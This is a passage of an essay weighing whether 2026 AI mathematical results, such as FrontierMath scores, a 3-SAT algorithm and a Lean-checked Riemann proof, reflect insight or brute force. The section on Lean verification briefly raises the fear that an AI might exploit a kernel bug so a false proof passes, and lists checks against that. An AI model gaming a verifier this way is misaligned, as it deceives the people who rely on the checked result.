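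GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the Dallas experiment on a later model gave the opposite result. Changing the state changed the capital, as it would for a person. But the link between a state and its capital is a recorded fact, not a causal relation. A better test of Mitchell and Krakauer's demand would take a mechanism that few people have written about, change one part of it, and ask the model what the rest would do.

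## Mathematical questions with no recorded answer

A model can do well on an exam because its training text contained the questions, as some models did on school arithmetic. That cannot happen when nobody has published the answer. In 2026 AI systems answered many such questions, from private test problems to a conjecture that had been open since 1859.

### A private exam

The research group Epoch AI designed the FrontierMath benchmark to keep its answers out of training data. Mathematicians write new problems for it, and Epoch publishes only a few samples. Each problem has one answer, such as a very large number, that a program can check and a solver is unlikely to guess. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems.

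The problems are not entirely secret, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen many of them with their solutions, though Epoch withholds some. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that the company had not seen and 5 of the 28 that it had. If leaked answers explained the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen.

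When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

These scores are very good evidence of reliable performance on new problems, but they cover only final answers. A solver can sometimes reach the right number by working out small cases, noticing a pattern and trusting it. Mathematicians do this too, but they don't consider the question settled until someone proves the answer.

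### Proofs by exhaustion

The proof of the four-colour theorem is a clear example of brute force in mathematics. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any counterexample would have to contain at least one from a set of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample.

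The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour that many numbers. Their program ruled out huge groups of colourings at once, much as alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play in chess. It finished in about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

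In both cases people worked out how to reduce the problem to a finite list, and the computer went through the list. Nobody learned from the second proof why the limit is 7,825. If the 2026 results were brute force in this sense, they would also consist of long lists of cases.

### A faster way to satisfy a formula

Heule and colleagues turned their question into a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. For the triple 3, 4, 5, one condition is that at least one of the numbers is red, and another is that at least one is blue.

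The course text *Satisfiability* describes the obvious method, which is to try all 2^n combinations of values for n variables. For 100 variables that is about 10^30. By 2026 researchers had reduced the growth to about 1.307^n, or around 420 billion for 100 variables, but since 2005 each improvement had changed only the fourth decimal place or later. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the work must always grow exponentially with n, and many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it.

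Two companies' models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In the title of its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, o(n) stands for an exponent that becomes a vanishingly small fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm is therefore eventually faster than 1.307^n, 1.01^n and c^n for any other constant c greater than 1. On 26 October OpenAI released its own refutation, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

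No list of cases could have produced this result, because the algorithm has to work on formulas of every size. "No human input" does not cover the model's training, which presumably included decades of papers on 3-SAT. The refutation is therefore evidence that a model can go beyond its sources without help, but not that it doesn't need them.

### Who supplied the ideas for the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that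 all the function's non-trivial zeros should lie on a single line. There are infinitely many of these zeros, so checking them one at a time could refute the hypothesis but never prove it.

Claude had worked on the zeta function before the proof. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself do the vetting. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said the result was an unintended by-product of a request about the full problem.

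Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He started from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler setting in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov builds a function of limited degree D that has a zero repeated m times at every point he wants to count. Such a function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/m points. Counting repeats requires derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

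*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a toy problem and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, each of which would replace one of Stepanov's repeats. A theta lift is a standard way to carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which is about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

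Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise of it should be treated with caution, though he also had a reason to keep the credit for himself. He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof uses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than the 3-SAT algorithm of what a model can do alone, but Claude produced the step that Alpöge found most surprising.

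### How Lean checked the proof

Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users write a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from earlier ones. The kernel can do this without understanding the subject. Researchers found errors in the kernel during 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls some people fearing that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen a model do this without being asked.

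Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four things to check about Lean code written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean, and the code must compile, prove that statement rather than a similar one, and not rely on a fault in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all four a day after the release.

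The statement was safe from tampering because people had written it earlier, in the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved never to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026) found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

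The theorem is therefore as secure as any in mathematics. But Lean does not check an accompanying explanation in ordinary language. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

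The original Lean proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the compact edition, which has about 76,000 lines in 794 files. Another edition, which is easier to read and probably the fairer comparison, has about 300,000 lines, making it about 57 times shorter than the original.

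A large reduction in size doesn't by itself prove that a proof contains ideas, since people have shortened exhaustive proofs as well.

| Proof | First version | Shorter version | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | More than 1,800 arrangements | 633 arrangements (1997) | A shorter list to check |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | Almost 200 terabytes | 68 gigabytes | Instructions for rebuilding the long proof |
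| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | 76,000 lines | A chain of general theorems |

The Pythagorean proof shrank by a factor of nearly 3,000, far more than the Riemann proof, but it must be expanded again before anyone can check it. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof is complete as it stands. Most of the 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, which supports the sceptic's picture of a machine that produces text in bulk. The remaining lines form an argument rather than a list of cases, which counts against calling the proof brute force in the sense that applies to the 1976 and 2016 proofs.

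*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines that argument. The chains of theta lifts, with other tools from modern number theory, give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, and the limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums past the limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit.

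Mathematicians who looked at the work early on were struck by its range. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a first look it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses on 22 November. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation in December but did not derive the crucial arithmetic bound.

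### Deep Blue again

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared Claude's approach to the search that beat Garry Kasparov. In his view, proving a theorem means finding one route to it from the axioms among enormously many branching lines of reasoning, and only an AI trained on every field can search all the fields together. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs by field. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links joining different fields, 29 per cent. Zador is not a mathematician, and his program assigned fields based on the names of files and results, so the figures are rough.

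Wide reading is different from wide search. If each of the 76,000 lines had offered only two choices, there would be about 10^22,878 possible texts, and no computer could try a noticeable fraction of them. Something had to select the promising ones, as learned judgement does in Go programs, and 650 failed ideas is a tiny search compared with Deep Blue's. Zador also recalls Terence Tao saying in March that a problem like this would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The high share of links between fields is at least consistent with a new connection.

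A sceptic has a better argument, based on the checker. Suppose a proof has 794 parts, and a generator needs a thousand attempts to get each part right. If it could check only the finished proof, it might need 1,000^794, or 10^2,382, attempts. If Lean checks each part separately, 794,000 attempts are enough. A checker that can keep checking indefinitely and is practically never wrong lets a rather poor generator succeed through volume, with little insight into any part.

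This argument works only once someone has divided the proof into the right parts. Lean can be used to confirm that a lemma is true, but not to tell whether it will help prove the theorem. For example, Lean could not have supplied the choice of a chain about √X long. Checked generation can therefore explain how Claude filled in thousands of details, and perhaps why the first version was so long, but it explains the plan much less well. Claude may still have made many bad plans before the good one, as it did in the earlier work on the zeta function.

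### Proofs that people cannot yet follow

Alpöge and Claude did write a version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge refused to publish it because it was unreadable. The first theorem began with an explanation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. A mathematician who had just proved the Riemann hypothesis would not think that worth including.

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's comment, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had raised the same problem in September in *After Math*, over the Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and reuse. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli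 and Duede hold that a certified answer without an intelligible proof is not a real solution.

Their argument concerns what people gain from a proof, so it leaves open what the machine understands. A student who can't follow a lecture learns little about whether the lecturer understands the subject. The objection is stronger if we accept David Ferrucci's demand for reasons that others can judge. The 250,000 pages from Claude did not meet that demand. But Claude helped produce the much shorter Lean proof within five days, and the 3-SAT result shows that people can sometimes simplify a machine's proof almost at once. In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, Tao called for more credit for people who give a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

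### Choosing research without a checker

Mathematicians also have to decide which questions and methods are worth pursuing, and no program can certify such a decision. The nearest test of this skill is in AI safety research. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

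The test is small. Random guessing would get 46 pairs right on average and would at least match the best model's score of about 55 roughly 4 per cent of the time, so the apparent decline between the two runs could be mostly noise. The labels are also experts' opinions, which may be wrong. Even so, if the models' skill in mathematics came from a general ability to recognise good ideas, one would expect the newer models to do better than chance.

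The result fits the sceptic's view that models excel where training can reward answers that a machine can check. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, because a model could have learned to judge lemmas well from millions of checked proofs and still have no judgement about safety research. A closer test would give models and number theorists pairs of unproved lemmas from an ongoing project, ask which lemma in each pair would turn out to be useful, and compare their answers with the finished proof.
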